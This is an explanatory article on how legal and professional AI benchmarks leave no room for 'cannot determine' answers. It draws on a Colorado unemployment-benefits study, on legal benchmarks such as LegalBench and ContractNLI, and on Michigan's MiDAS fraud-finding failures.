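# Benchmarks that assume every question has an answer, and what changes when "cannot determine" can be correct

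## What does a benchmark assume when every question has a definite answer?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. Researchers give several models the same questions, mark the replies in the same way and compare the scores. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, adopts a common definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community shares to compare methods. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) includes benchmarks in Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models.

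Most benchmarks, in law and other fields, supply every fact the model needs and count one definite answer as correct. But professionals such as benefits officers and doctors often have files that do not settle the question, and they should then say so and find out more. A test in which every question has a definite answer cannot show whether a model would do that.

An item is one question or case in a benchmark. The answer key lists the answer that counts as correct for each item. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key, and a leaderboard ranks models by a score such as accuracy. Because accuracy is an average, two models with the same accuracy can fail on different items. In a statistical report, NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated 22 language models on three popular benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of items as well as the accuracy of models.

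The answer key also limits which replies can earn credit. If it contains only "eligible" and "ineligible", a model that replies "the file does not settle this" scores zero on that item, even if the reply is sensible.

### A worker quits after a pay cut

Unemployment insurance pays temporary income to people who lose their work through no fault of their own. Officials called adjudicators decide who qualifies. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 test questions on Colorado's scheme. The Stanford University team worked with the state's labor department, which gave them access to the internal guidance that adjudicators learn from.

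In one case, an employer cuts a worker's hourly rate from $35 to $25 and says the cut is permanent, citing budget constraints. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect. The prevailing rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38 an hour. The question is whether the worker is eligible for benefits.

Colorado awards full benefits to someone who left a job because of an "unreasonable reduction" in pay. To judge whether a cut was unreasonable, the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (2021) requires officials to consider at least whether the employer cut the pay of everyone in the same class of work or only of this person, the general state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether other workers in similar jobs agreed to the cut. The guidance in the Stanford study also requires the worker to have objected to the new pay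 and not accepted it, which the statute's paragraph on pay cuts does not mention.

The file contains nothing about an objection or about other workers' pay. For simplicity, suppose further facts show that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker meets the routine conditions, such as having earned enough beforehand. The only open question is then whether the worker objected. The worker meets this requirement if they protested and left when the employer refused to change the terms, but not if they signed the new terms and walked out some days later.

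Someone writing an ordinary benchmark would fill this gap before giving the case to a model, for instance by adding that the worker told the manager in writing that the new rate was unacceptable. The model would then choose between "eligible" and "ineligible", and the correct answer would be "eligible". If the added sentence said instead that the worker signed the new terms, the correct answer would be "ineligible". Both versions are good items, and they test whether a model can apply a rule to facts. But the benchmark writer has already done part of the adjudicator's job, which is to notice that the rule requires a certain fact and check whether the file contains it.

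That part of the job is large in real claims. According to Afane and colleagues, claimants may not know which facts matter legally, employers may characterize what happened without giving details, and the two sides may contradict each other on the point that decides the case.

An item is a complete case if its stated facts and rules settle the outcome. The pay-cut file without the sentence about an objection is an inconclusive case, so the correct answer is "cannot determine". Inconclusive cases make up 56% of the Colorado questions. Four leading AI systems, given an ordinary prompt, recognized only 15% of them on average.

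### Three ways of not answering

A model may reply "I can't answer that" for different reasons. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on abstention, defined as any refusal to answer, and looks for reasons to abstain in the question, the model's own knowledge and human values. For professional tests, it helps to give the three resulting behaviors separate names.

Deferral is saying that the information given does not settle the question. For example: "The file does not show whether the worker objected to the cut, so eligibility cannot be determined yet." A better lawyer with the same file would have to say the same. (The survey's category is wider than this, since it also takes in ambiguous questions and questions that no human or model could answer.)

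A model abstains from ignorance when a question has an answer that the model lacks. For example, a model is asked how long Colorado disqualifies a worker dismissed for gross misconduct, and it replies, "I don't know." The 2021 statute sets the period at 26 weeks.

A model refuses when it declines a request because of policy, regardless of what it knows. For example, a model asked to forge a letter of protest for a worker who never objected might reply, "I can't help with fabricating evidence."

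These responses differ in what should happen next. After a deferral, someone should call the worker or the employer. After an admission of ignorance, someone should look up the rule or ask a better-informed system. After a refusal, there is nothing to find out. Afane and colleagues stress that in adjudication, deferral is a step in the legal procedure, because insufficient evidence requires the agency to gather more.

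They also separate deferral from confidence. Work on confidence concerns how sure a model should be of its answer given the information it has, while deferral depends on whether that information is enough for any answer. In the pay-cut case, suppose that most people who quit over a pay cut have complained about it first. A model could then reasonably think this worker probably objected, but it would still be wrong to write "eligible", because eligibility under the guidance depends on whether this worker did object, and the file has no evidence either way.

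Tests do not always distinguish these behaviors. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, uses a second language model to judge whether a reply counts as abstention. The judge is instructed to accept "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say". For unanswerable questions, a reply counts as appropriate if the model recognizes either that the answer is unknown or that it is outside the model's own knowledge. A model that notices missing information in a file could therefore get the same credit as one that doesn't understand the governing law. This scoring is good enough for counting how often models abstain, but it would be a poor guide for a benefits office, which needs to know what to ask the claimant.

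### Five outcomes, of which most tests can record three

If a benchmark contains both complete and inconclusive cases and accepts "cannot determine" as a reply, each item has one of five outcomes. Wen and colleagues use a nearly identical grid of outcomes.

| | Definite answer that matches the key | Definite answer that does not match the key | "Cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete case** | Right decision | Wrong decision | Unneeded deferral |
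| **Inconclusive case** | Impossible | Premature determination | Right deferral |

In the version of the pay-cut case where the worker protested in writing, the file contains everything the rule requires. "Eligible" is therefore the right decision, "ineligible" is a wrong one, and "cannot determine" is an unneeded deferral. Without the sentence about the protest, "cannot determine" becomes the right deferral, and "eligible" and "ineligible" both become premature determinations. "Eligible" is premature even if a phone call the next day shows that the worker did protest, because the model had no basis for that answer when it gave it.

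The survey's table puts every kind of non-answer, including ignorance and refusal, in a single column headed "Abstained", so a model that abstains for a bad reason gets credit if the case happens to be inconclusive. A stricter test would require the model to name the missing fact.

With all five outcomes in play, accuracy is

(right decisions + right deferrals) ÷ all items.

In a test that contains only complete cases, the lower row of the table is empty, so the test can't record a right deferral or a premature determination. Its accuracy is just right decisions divided by all items. This can hide a large difference between models. Suppose two models each match the key on 85 of 100 complete cases, but when given 100 inconclusive cases as well, one defers on 80 of them and the other on 5. Both would score 85% on the complete cases alone, but over all 200 items the first would score 82.5% and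 the second 45%.

When every case in a test has a definite answer, deferring scores zero, the same as a wrong decision, so a model uncertain between "eligible" and "ineligible" does better on average by guessing. Many such tests offer no third option, so a deferral is recorded as a wrong answer and can't be distinguished from one in the results.

### What premature determinations did in Michigan

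Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, issued tens of thousands of fraud findings against benefit claimants, many of them because information was missing. The state later reversed most of the findings the computer had made alone, but by then it had garnished wages and seized tax refunds to collect the penalties.

The usual figure for people wrongly accused is 20,000, and Afane and colleagues also give "over 20,000". That number matches an early, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had by then re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. The full count is higher. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers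 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself, about 34,000, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, about 10,000. These figures count findings rather than people, and one person could have several.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from December 2020, describes how MiDAS reached its answers. Fraud in Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation or omission. When MiDAS found a mismatch between a claimant's benefits and an employer's wage reports, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes only through an online account the claimant might no longer use. Claimants had 10 or 14 days to reply. If they didn't, the system entered a finding that they had knowingly deceived the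 state, although it had no way to establish whether they had intended to mislead anyone.

MiDAS filled gaps in the wage records in a similar way. When an employer had not itemized earnings by week, MiDAS spread the quarter's total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight without work. In the spring of 2017, partway through the review of cases that had involved some staff, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of that year's reversals to this averaging.

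MiDAS ran on fixed if-then rules, so its record is not evidence of how a language model would behave. Some of the harm also came from badly worded notices and out-of-date addresses. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency states that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. In those cases, MiDAS was right about the overpayment but wrong about intent, on which it had little or no evidence. The examiners who re-examined the files overturned every fraud finding that was based on a claimant's failure to reply.

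## Which legal and professional benchmarks leave no room for "cannot determine", and why?

Afane and colleagues argue that five legal benchmarks (LegalBench, CUAD, SARA, CaseHOLD and ContractNLI) assume there is enough information to determine the correct answer, and that none systematically tests whether a model can recognize when there isn't. The papers on these benchmarks mostly support this claim. But in CUAD and ContractNLI, the right response is often that a contract does not mention something, and one LegalBench task includes the label "It's ambiguous".

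The five benchmarks cover different kinds of legal work. SARA, introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020), is about tax statutes. CaseHOLD, introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021), is built from court opinions. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) and *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) test the reading of contracts. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 162 tasks that includes reworked parts of SARA, CUAD and ContractNLI.

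| Benchmark | What the model does | Possible answers | Any answer that means "not settled"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | Applies tax rules to a short case | The rule applies or does not; in 100 cases, a dollar amount | No |
| CaseHOLD | Picks the legal holding that fits a passage from a court opinion | One of five options | No |
| CUAD | Highlights clauses of 41 kinds in a contract | Passages from the contract, or nothing | No; highlighting nothing means the clause is absent |
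| ContractNLI | Compares 17 fixed statements with a contract | Entailed, contradicted or not mentioned | No; "not mentioned" means the contract is silent |
| LegalBench | Does 162 mostly short tasks | Two options in 112 tasks, multiple choice in 35, other formats in 15 | Rarely; the insurance task has "It's ambiguous" |

### Tax rules and court holdings

SARA is the best example of a benchmark that leaves no room for "cannot determine". Holzenberger and colleagues wrote 376 short cases about invented taxpayers, based on nine sections of the US tax code. Of these, 276 come in pairs, with one case in which a subsection's rule applies and one in which it does not. The other 100 ask how much tax someone owes. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), which reuses the 276 paired cases, allows only "Entailment" and "Contradiction" as answers.

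SARA uses a simplified version of the real tax code. Holzenberger and colleagues removed very specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure the remaining sections referred only to one another. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes the edited statutes as "self-contained and unambiguous".

To show that every case has an answer, Holzenberger and colleagues translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program answered every case correctly. Each rule in the program is true if the section applies and false otherwise. Prolog treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it, so a missing fact has the same effect as an untrue one. A Prolog version of the Colorado pay-cut case would find no record of an objection and return "requirement not met".

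CaseHOLD has no "cannot determine" option either. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a summary in parentheses that begins with "holding". Zheng and colleagues removed that summary from a passage and offered it alongside four summaries from other citations. Each of the 53,137 questions has a correct answer because a judge has already written one. The wrong options resemble the right one, but Zheng and colleagues left out any that were too similar to tell apart from it. A law student who tried the test got 94% right.

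### LegalBench and its insurance task

Guha and colleagues chose "legal reasoning questions with objectively correct answers" for LegalBench. They write that lawyers may reasonably reach different conclusions when facts are unclear or contested, and they set such cases aside for now. They list this as a limitation, since it makes LegalBench unhelpful for tasks where "reasonable minds may differ".

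For one task, an attorney wrote 200 yes/no questions about the terms of service of the 20 most-visited US websites, and the terms contain the answer to every question. In another, the model reads a clause from a privacy policy and decides whether it contains the answer to a given question. This comes closer to testing for missing information, but the model only has to sort clauses into relevant and irrelevant ones and never has to withhold a conclusion because the relevant clause is missing.

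The insurance task is the real exception, because its correct answer can be "It's ambiguous". Crowdworkers read an insurance policy and a claim, then chose between "covered", "not covered" and "can't decide". For each response, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would choose it. A response became the label only if the lower end was at least 50%, and otherwise the label was "It's ambiguous". If 55 of 100 workers said "covered", for example, the lower end would be below 50%, so the label would be "It's ambiguous" despite the majority. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training large models, also uses this task and reports 138 items.

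In one ambiguous item, a car salesman's policy covers identity theft unless it is "connected with the policyholder's business". Hackers break into his home WiFi, steal his social security number and open lines of credit in his name. People might disagree about this claim because "connected with" is vague, or because the file doesn't include whether the hackers found him through his work. More facts might not resolve the vagueness, but an insurer could investigate how the hackers found him. The label doesn't distinguish between these two problems, since it records only that laypeople did not clearly agree. Afane and colleagues do separate unclear rules from missing facts, and their study concerns missing facts.

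### When a contract does not mention something

CUAD contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students and lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause. Few contracts have all 41, so the right response is often to highlight nothing. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, notes that CUAD includes unanswerable questions, and *ContractEval* (2025), which reuses CUAD, gives these questions a zero-length label.

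The original scoring, however, gives a model no credit for recognizing that a contract lacks a clause. Hendrycks and colleagues measure precision (the share of highlighted passages that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant passages that the model highlights). When the clause is absent and the model highlights nothing, neither number changes, although highlighting a passage by mistake lowers precision.

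ContractNLI does reward "cannot determine" as an answer. Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and compared each with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." The contract may support the statement, contradict it or not mention it, and all three answers count equally towards accuracy. "Not mentioned" is a common label. But a system that ignores the contracts and gives each statement its most frequent label is still right 67.4% of the time.

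Reporting that a document doesn't mention something is still different from declining to decide. "Not mentioned" is a definite answer that anyone can check by reading the whole contract, and sometimes it settles the legal question. For example, one of CUAD's categories covers promises not to disparage the other party. If a contract contains no such promise, it doesn't forbid disparagement.

In the pay-cut case, the equivalent of "not mentioned" would be "the file does not mention an objection". To conclude that "eligibility cannot be determined", a model also has to know that Colorado's guidance requires an objection, and to see that nothing else in the file decides the case. The file omits many other details, such as the worker's job title, and most of them don't matter. A model could therefore do well on ContractNLI and still write "eligible" on the pay-cut case because it didn't connect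 the missing information to Colorado's requirement.

CUAD and ContractNLI are therefore consistent with the claim that existing benchmarks supply enough information for a correct answer. But they weaken the claim that none of the five tests whether a model can recognize missing information. ContractNLI tests part of that skill across thousands of items, and a model needs the skill to defer for the right reason. It would be more accurate to say that none of the five systematically tests whether a model will decline to state a legal outcome because a decisive fact is missing.

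Guha and colleagues dropped even the "not mentioned" label when they reused ContractNLI for LegalBench, turning it into 14 yes/no tasks on whether an excerpt supports a statement. The "no" items include both excerpts that contradict the statement and random excerpts about other subjects, so a model should answer "no" in either case. LegalBench also turns CUAD into 38 yes/no tasks on whether a clause is of a given type.

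### The leaderboards in 2026

LegalBench is still in use three years later. On October 13, 2026, the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had 151 entries. Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The 0.26-point gap between first and third is a weak reason for a benefits agency to prefer one model over another, especially when a model's willingness to defer has almost no effect on the score.

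Three older LegalBench entries come from model families that Afane and colleagues tested in the Colorado study. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.03%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking 84.08% and GPT 5.2 82.76%. The settings may not match the study's, but GPT 5.2, which scored lowest of the three on LegalBench, deferred most often on Colorado's inconclusive cases.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a newer test that the company updated in August 2026, has no fixed answer options. A model searches case law and the web, then writes a full answer to a legal question. Practicing lawyers wrote 413 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric, a list of the points a correct answer must contain. Rubrics have about nine points on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it satisfies all of them. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 55.29% by that standard and 90.58% with partial credit.

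A rubric could easily give credit for noting that the file does not show whether the worker objected. Vals AI's listed question types include conflicting authorities and whether a rule is still in force, but not missing facts. The company released only five sample questions and keeps the 208 test questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether some rubrics give credit for "cannot determine" anyway.

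One of the samples includes a fact that a real client might not mention and a lawyer would have to ask about. A Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers, the refrigeration fails, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm and whether that firm is responsible for the defects. Much depends on whether this is a "finance lease", in which the leasing firm provides the money and does not guarantee the goods. Under Virginia law, such a lease must meet one of four conditions about notice. The included fact is that the company received a complete copy of the purchase agreement before signing, which satisfies one of them.

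### Why benchmark authors choose settled questions

One reason is where the material comes from. CaseHOLD uses published opinions, and by the time a judge publishes an opinion, the court has usually gathered its evidence and reached a result. Other benchmark material comes from work that lawyers have already finished. For example, 34 LegalBench tasks come from MAUD, a dataset based on an American Bar Association study in which lawyers answered a fixed list of questions about merger agreements. LegalBench also mentions the many evaluations that rely on professional exams such as the bar exam, and cautions that exams do not always represent how people would use the models. Agencies and law firms hold the files in which someone still needs to gather information, and most of those files are confidential.

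There is little evidence for a second possible reason, that benchmark creators deleted items on which experts disagreed. The closest example in LegalBench is a set of tasks on identifying the area of law that a person's problem falls under. Law students and lawyers voted on posts from an online legal advice forum, and a label became final only after enough consistent votes. For CUAD, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced disagreement beforehand with more than 100 pages of labeling rules and three further checks of every annotation. Both procedures favor clear answers, but neither shows that anyone discarded inconclusive cases. The insurance task made disagreement a separate label.

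Guha, Nyarko and colleagues explain in their handbook chapter *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (2024) that most legal benchmarks use multiple choice or classification because free text is hard to evaluate. A program can compare "B" with an answer key, but a correct written answer can be worded in many ways, and the most rigorous way to check it is to have a lawyer read it. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler format is cheaper but misses essential parts of legal reasoning, such as identifying the relevant principle and applying it to the facts.

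This explains why few benchmarks ask for written reasons, but it doesn't explain the lack of a third option. A program can grade "cannot determine" as easily as "eligible", just as it grades "not mentioned" in ContractNLI. Grading is harder when a test also requires the model to name the missing fact, because that answer is free text. Automated judges have made grading free text more practical. Vals AI uses GPT 5.4 to grade its research benchmark and reports that the model's grades matched the majority vote of three human experts 87.4% of the time.

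Experts are also expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues value the work behind CUAD at over $2 million. They assume that each of 9,283 pages was reviewed at least four times, at five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour, which comes to between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. Law students did the labeling and lawyers checked it, so the figure estimates the work's value rather than the amount paid. The 2024 chapter contrasts crowdworkers at $15 to $30 an hour with lawyers who can charge clients over $1,000.

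Expert labelling is expensive, so benchmark authors tend to use material that already has answers. Zheng and colleagues used a program to extract CaseHOLD's questions from existing opinions, so they did not have to pay a lawyer to write or label each one. A program cannot extract inconclusive cases this way, because no judge has marked where a fact is missing. An expert has to know everything the rule requires and confirm that the remaining facts do not settle the case another way. The expert may also have to repeat this work for each jurisdiction. For example, the pay-cut file is inconclusive under guidance that requires an objection, but it could be complete in a state without that requirement.

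### Who would build a test with missing facts?

The organizations that build benchmarks have their own reasons to avoid inconclusive cases. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, PNAS, July 2026) examines who could supply public tests of legal AI and what would hold each group back. It notes that little public information exists on how often legal research tools decline to answer. The article discusses legal benchmarks in general, but much of its argument applies to inconclusive cases.

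Companies that sell legal AI have money and technical skill, but they benefit from tests that make their products look good. The PNAS article describes a press release in which Paxton AI announced accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognize whether one case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that even models that only count words get nearly perfect scores. A company like this would have little to gain from publishing a test like Colorado's, on which leading systems did badly.

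Law firms see incomplete files every day. But a firm that finds out which tool handles them best has little reason to share the result, because it gives the firm an advantage over its competitors.

Academics are more independent, but they often lack money and rarely see how lawyers use these tools. Adding inconclusive versions of existing LegalBench items would be useful, but academics get little credit for such modest changes to an existing benchmark because journals and conferences reward novelty.

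Government bodies have a mandate to serve the public but usually lack the necessary technical expertise. The Colorado study addressed this by pairing a government agency with academics, but few researchers have that kind of access.

### The case for definite answers

Questions with definite answers still have advantages. They are cheap to grade, so researchers can use thousands of them and rerun the test whenever a new model comes out. Grading with a multiple-choice key is also consistent. The key may contain errors, but the same answer always gets the same mark. By contrast, when human experts graded answers for Vals AI's research benchmark, an individual reviewer agreed with the majority of three only 83.4% of the time on average.

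Outsiders can also check the answers in SARA and CaseHOLD. They can run SARA's Prolog program to see which rule produced an answer, or look up the opinion behind a CaseHOLD question. The Colorado benchmark is harder to check because Afane and colleagues are releasing their questions but cannot publish the state guidance that determines which facts are necessary. A reader who thinks an "inconclusive" case does have an answer may be unable to confirm it.

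Definite answers also make errors easier to interpret. If a model has every fact it needs and still gets the outcome wrong, it has misread the facts or misapplied the law. Any test of deferral needs some cases with complete facts, because otherwise a system that always replied "cannot determine" would get a perfect score.

How much a score on complete cases matters in practice depends on who makes sure the file is complete. If an online form requires the worker to answer every relevant question before submitting a claim, the model will mostly see complete cases, so accuracy on them is a reasonable guide to its performance. But if the model receives whatever the worker and the employer happened to write, as in much of unemployment insurance, the score doesn't measure how well it handles incomplete files, which is a large part of the job.

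## When is "cannot determine" the correct answer?

A case is inconclusive if two ways of filling in its unstated facts, both consistent with the file, lead to different outcomes under the governing rules. Otherwise, the case is complete, even if the file leaves out many facts.

In symbols, let F be the stated facts. A completion w is a fuller account of events that agrees with F and answers every question the rules ask, and out(w) is the outcome the rules give for it. The case is inconclusive if there are completions w₁ and w₂ with

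out(w₁) ≠ out(w₂).

A benchmark writer can prove that an item is inconclusive by writing down two such completions. Proving that an item is complete is harder, because the claim must hold for every completion.

### Testing the pay-cut file

The test takes five steps in the Colorado pay-cut case.

1. List what the rules require. If the cut was unreasonable, as before, the state's guidance still requires that the worker objected and did not accept the new terms.
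2. Find a requirement that the file leaves open. Here it is the objection.
3. Write one completion. The worker emails a protest, the manager refuses to change the rate, and the worker leaves. The outcome is "eligible".
4. Write another. The worker signs a form accepting $25 an hour, works four more days and quits. The outcome is "ineligible".
5. Check both against the file. Each has a permanent cut from $35 to $25 and a worker who quits within a week, so both are consistent with it. "Cannot determine" is correct.

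The Colorado Court of Appeals has decided cases that resemble both completions, although those cases were about changes in duties and workload. In *Nimmo v. Town of Monument* (1987), a town abolished a supervisor's post and kept him on as an ordinary maintenance worker. He filed a grievance and sued, stayed for six months and then quit. The court awarded him full benefits because his protests showed that he had not accepted the change. In *Jennings v. Industrial Commission of State of Colorado* (1984), a social worker quit over a heavier caseload, but she had worked under it for seven months and taken a pay raise during that time. The court upheld the denial of benefits.

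A third case was missing the same information as the pay-cut file. In *Musgrave v. Eben Ezer Lutheran Institute* (1986), an employer divided a department head's job in two and cut her salary, and she quit about two months later. The state commission denied her benefits without finding out whether she had accepted the new conditions. The court set the denial aside and sent the case back for further findings.

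The outcome of a completion depends on which rules apply. Suppose the worker in the pay-cut case said nothing and left at the end of the week. Under the guidance, the worker is ineligible because they never objected. But the court in *Musgrave* held that the statute did not require the department head to use the grievance procedure or talk to her supervisor first. It asked whether she had acquiesced, and a worker who quits within a week hardly seems to have acquiesced. The pay-cut file is inconclusive under either approach, because the worker may have protested or may have signed.

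The federal government applies a similar test to automated decisions. Some states let a computer decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant is looking for work, from the claimant's answers alone. The U.S. Department of Labor's handbook for reviewing state decisions, revised in March 2012, requires that the "facts must lead to only one conclusion on the issue". If they don't, a human adjudicator has to step in.

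Under the handbook, reviewers also penalize premature determinations. They score a sample of each state's decisions out of 100, and a decision needs at least 95 to pass. If the adjudicator neither obtained a critical fact nor made a reasonable attempt to get it, the reviewer marks the use of the law "Questionable" and deducts 15 points. The decision then fails, even though the reviewer has not shown that its outcome was wrong.

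### Which completions count?

A benchmark needs background assumptions, because almost every case would be inconclusive if every logical possibility counted. For example, the pay-cut file doesn't rule out that the worker secretly had another job all along. Afane and colleagues treat stated facts as true unless another stated fact contradicts them. In their more detailed prompt, they also tell the model to assume that the claimant is able to work, is available and has earned enough, unless the file indicates otherwise.

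Their standard prompt, which produced the 15% result on inconclusive cases, doesn't include that assumption. A model could therefore have deferred on a complete case because nobody had confirmed the claimant's wages, and the answer key would have marked that deferral as unnecessary.

Real agencies also decide cases without certainty. An earlier edition of the federal handbook, the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005), tells states to investigate until they can act with "reasonable assurance", but not for so long that payments are unduly late. The completions that matter are those a competent adjudicator would ask about before deciding. This leaves some room for judgment, but not much in the pay-cut case, where the guidance requires the objection.

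### The gap formula in the Colorado study

Afane and colleagues use a formula instead of completions. If R is the set of requirements in the governing law and F is the set of facts in the query q, the information gap is

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}.

A system should decide the case only if G is empty. Otherwise, it should answer "inconclusive" and name the missing information.

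Read literally, this formula gives the wrong answer when the facts show that a requirement has failed. Suppose a worker must not have accepted the new terms, and the file includes the form on which the worker accepted them. That requirement is "not satisfied", so it belongs to G, and the system has to answer "inconclusive". But no decisive fact is missing, and the correct answer is "ineligible".

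The problem affects every denial of this type. If R lists the conditions for receiving benefits, an ineligible claimant fails at least one of them, so G is never empty. A system that followed the formula literally could award benefits or defer, but never deny a claim.

The paper's text shows that Afane and colleagues meant something narrower than the literal formula. Their system, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), is a chain of prompts that checks for missing information before it allows a decision. It marks each requirement as either satisfied or "unaddressed", meaning that the relevant information is missing from the file or incomplete. Only an unaddressed requirement can block a decision. A signed acceptance does address the requirement, so SPEC can deny the claim. It decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly, which would have been impossible under the literal formula.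 A clearer version of the formula would sort requirements into satisfied, failed and open, and put only the open ones in G.

Even an unresolved requirement doesn't always justify deferral. Suppose the worker signed the new terms, and the file contains too little to judge whether the cut was unreasonable. The worker loses either way, so the file is complete enough to decide the case. Afane and colleagues call a gap critical if the missing item is required by statute or case law, or if it is "outcome-determinative". Because the statute requires the cut to be unreasonable, the first part of that definition would still block a decision here. But SPEC's last reviewing step is to check whether each gap could change the outcome, which leads to the correct answer, "ineligible".

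A missing fact is outcome-determinative if two completions that differ only in that fact have different outcomes. Every inconclusive case has at least one such fact, provided that the missing facts can vary independently. If we change one fact at a time to turn a completion in which the worker wins into one in which the worker loses, the outcome must flip at some step, and the fact changed at that step is outcome-determinative. A model that correctly defers on such a case can therefore always name a missing fact worth asking about.

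Adjudicators already skip questions that can't change the result. If a worker quit because "the job was boring", the U.S. Department of Labor's handbook does not require the adjudicator to investigate working conditions or what the worker did to improve them. Courts do the same. In *Bara v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office*, as summarized in *Colorado Lawyer*, a worker lost benefits for breaking her employer's vaccination rule, and the court did not rule on a second possible ground for disqualification because the first had settled the case.

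A checklist can also leave out a decisive fact. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1986), a supermarket cut a part-time worker's pay by 80 cents an hour, to the rate other part-time workers received. The manager was unhappy with her reliability but had never told her so. The court held that the cut was unreasonable because she had no chance to correct the problem. Colorado's statute lists four factors for pay cuts and lets officials consider others. A warning about performance is not among the four, so someone who checked only those would not have asked whether she had been warned.

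### Conflicting accounts, unclear law and other problems

A missing fact is only one reason why a question may have no definite answer. The table gives an example of each main reason.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is absent | The file contains nothing about whether the worker objected | A call to the worker or the employer |
| Accounts conflict | The worker describes protesting, but the manager remembers the worker agreeing | Documents, witnesses or a judgment about who is more credible |
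| The law is unclear | The worker complained only to a colleague, and no rule settles whether that is an objection | A court ruling or clearer guidance |
| A guideline gives no directive | A doctor has a patient's full records, but the guideline makes no recommendation for such patients | Further research or the doctor's own judgment |
| The question has a false premise | The question is how long the worker's dismissal delays benefits, but the worker quit | Correcting the question |

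The test needs a small change when accounts conflict. If the worker's story and the manager's story both counted as stated facts, no completion could agree with the file. The stated facts are therefore that the worker gave one account and the manager gave another. The worker is right in some completions, and the manager is right in others.

Afane and colleagues treat any conflict between worker and employer on a decisive point as a critical gap. That rule is too broad, because the file sometimes contains enough to resolve the conflict. A memo to Massachusetts claims staff, *M. G. L. Chapter 151A, §74* (Connolly, 2010), gives the example of a van monitor fired for allegedly dragging a child out of his seat. She denied it. Her employer cited three witnesses at the child's school but could not provide their statements or any more information about them. According to the memo, her direct account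 outweighs the unsupported reports, so an adjudicator can decide the case.

When the law is unclear, collecting more facts may not help. The completions test varies the facts under fixed rules, but here the reading of the rule varies. If two reasonable readings lead to different outcomes on the same facts, the stated rules do not settle the case.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to measure this. They ask several "reasonable interpreters" whether some conduct complies with a rule, and calculate the entropy of the answers:

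D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y. D is zero if everyone agrees and highest if they split evenly. He and colleagues used five language models as interpreters and took 56 rules from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models, such as a rule that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. This probably overstates the ambiguity, since a single dissenting model may just be wrong.

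A model can also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses 500 questions based on federal appeals in which the judges split two to one. Each question contains the facts and the best arguments for both sides, and the model has to choose a winner. Three models from 2024 were given every question 20 times, with settings meant to minimize randomness. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

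This kind of instability would be an unreliable guide to which cases are inconclusive, because it depends more on the model than on the question. Only 24 questions made all three models unstable, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine in ten questions, even though every question had divided the judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also kept a definite answer key, in which the side that won in court counts as correct. GPT-4o matched it 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%.

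A confident answer can hide that the law is unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a judge who asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word could mean changing how land looks or just maintaining it. The paper argues that the model's reply presents one reading as fact and leaves out the rival readings in dispute.

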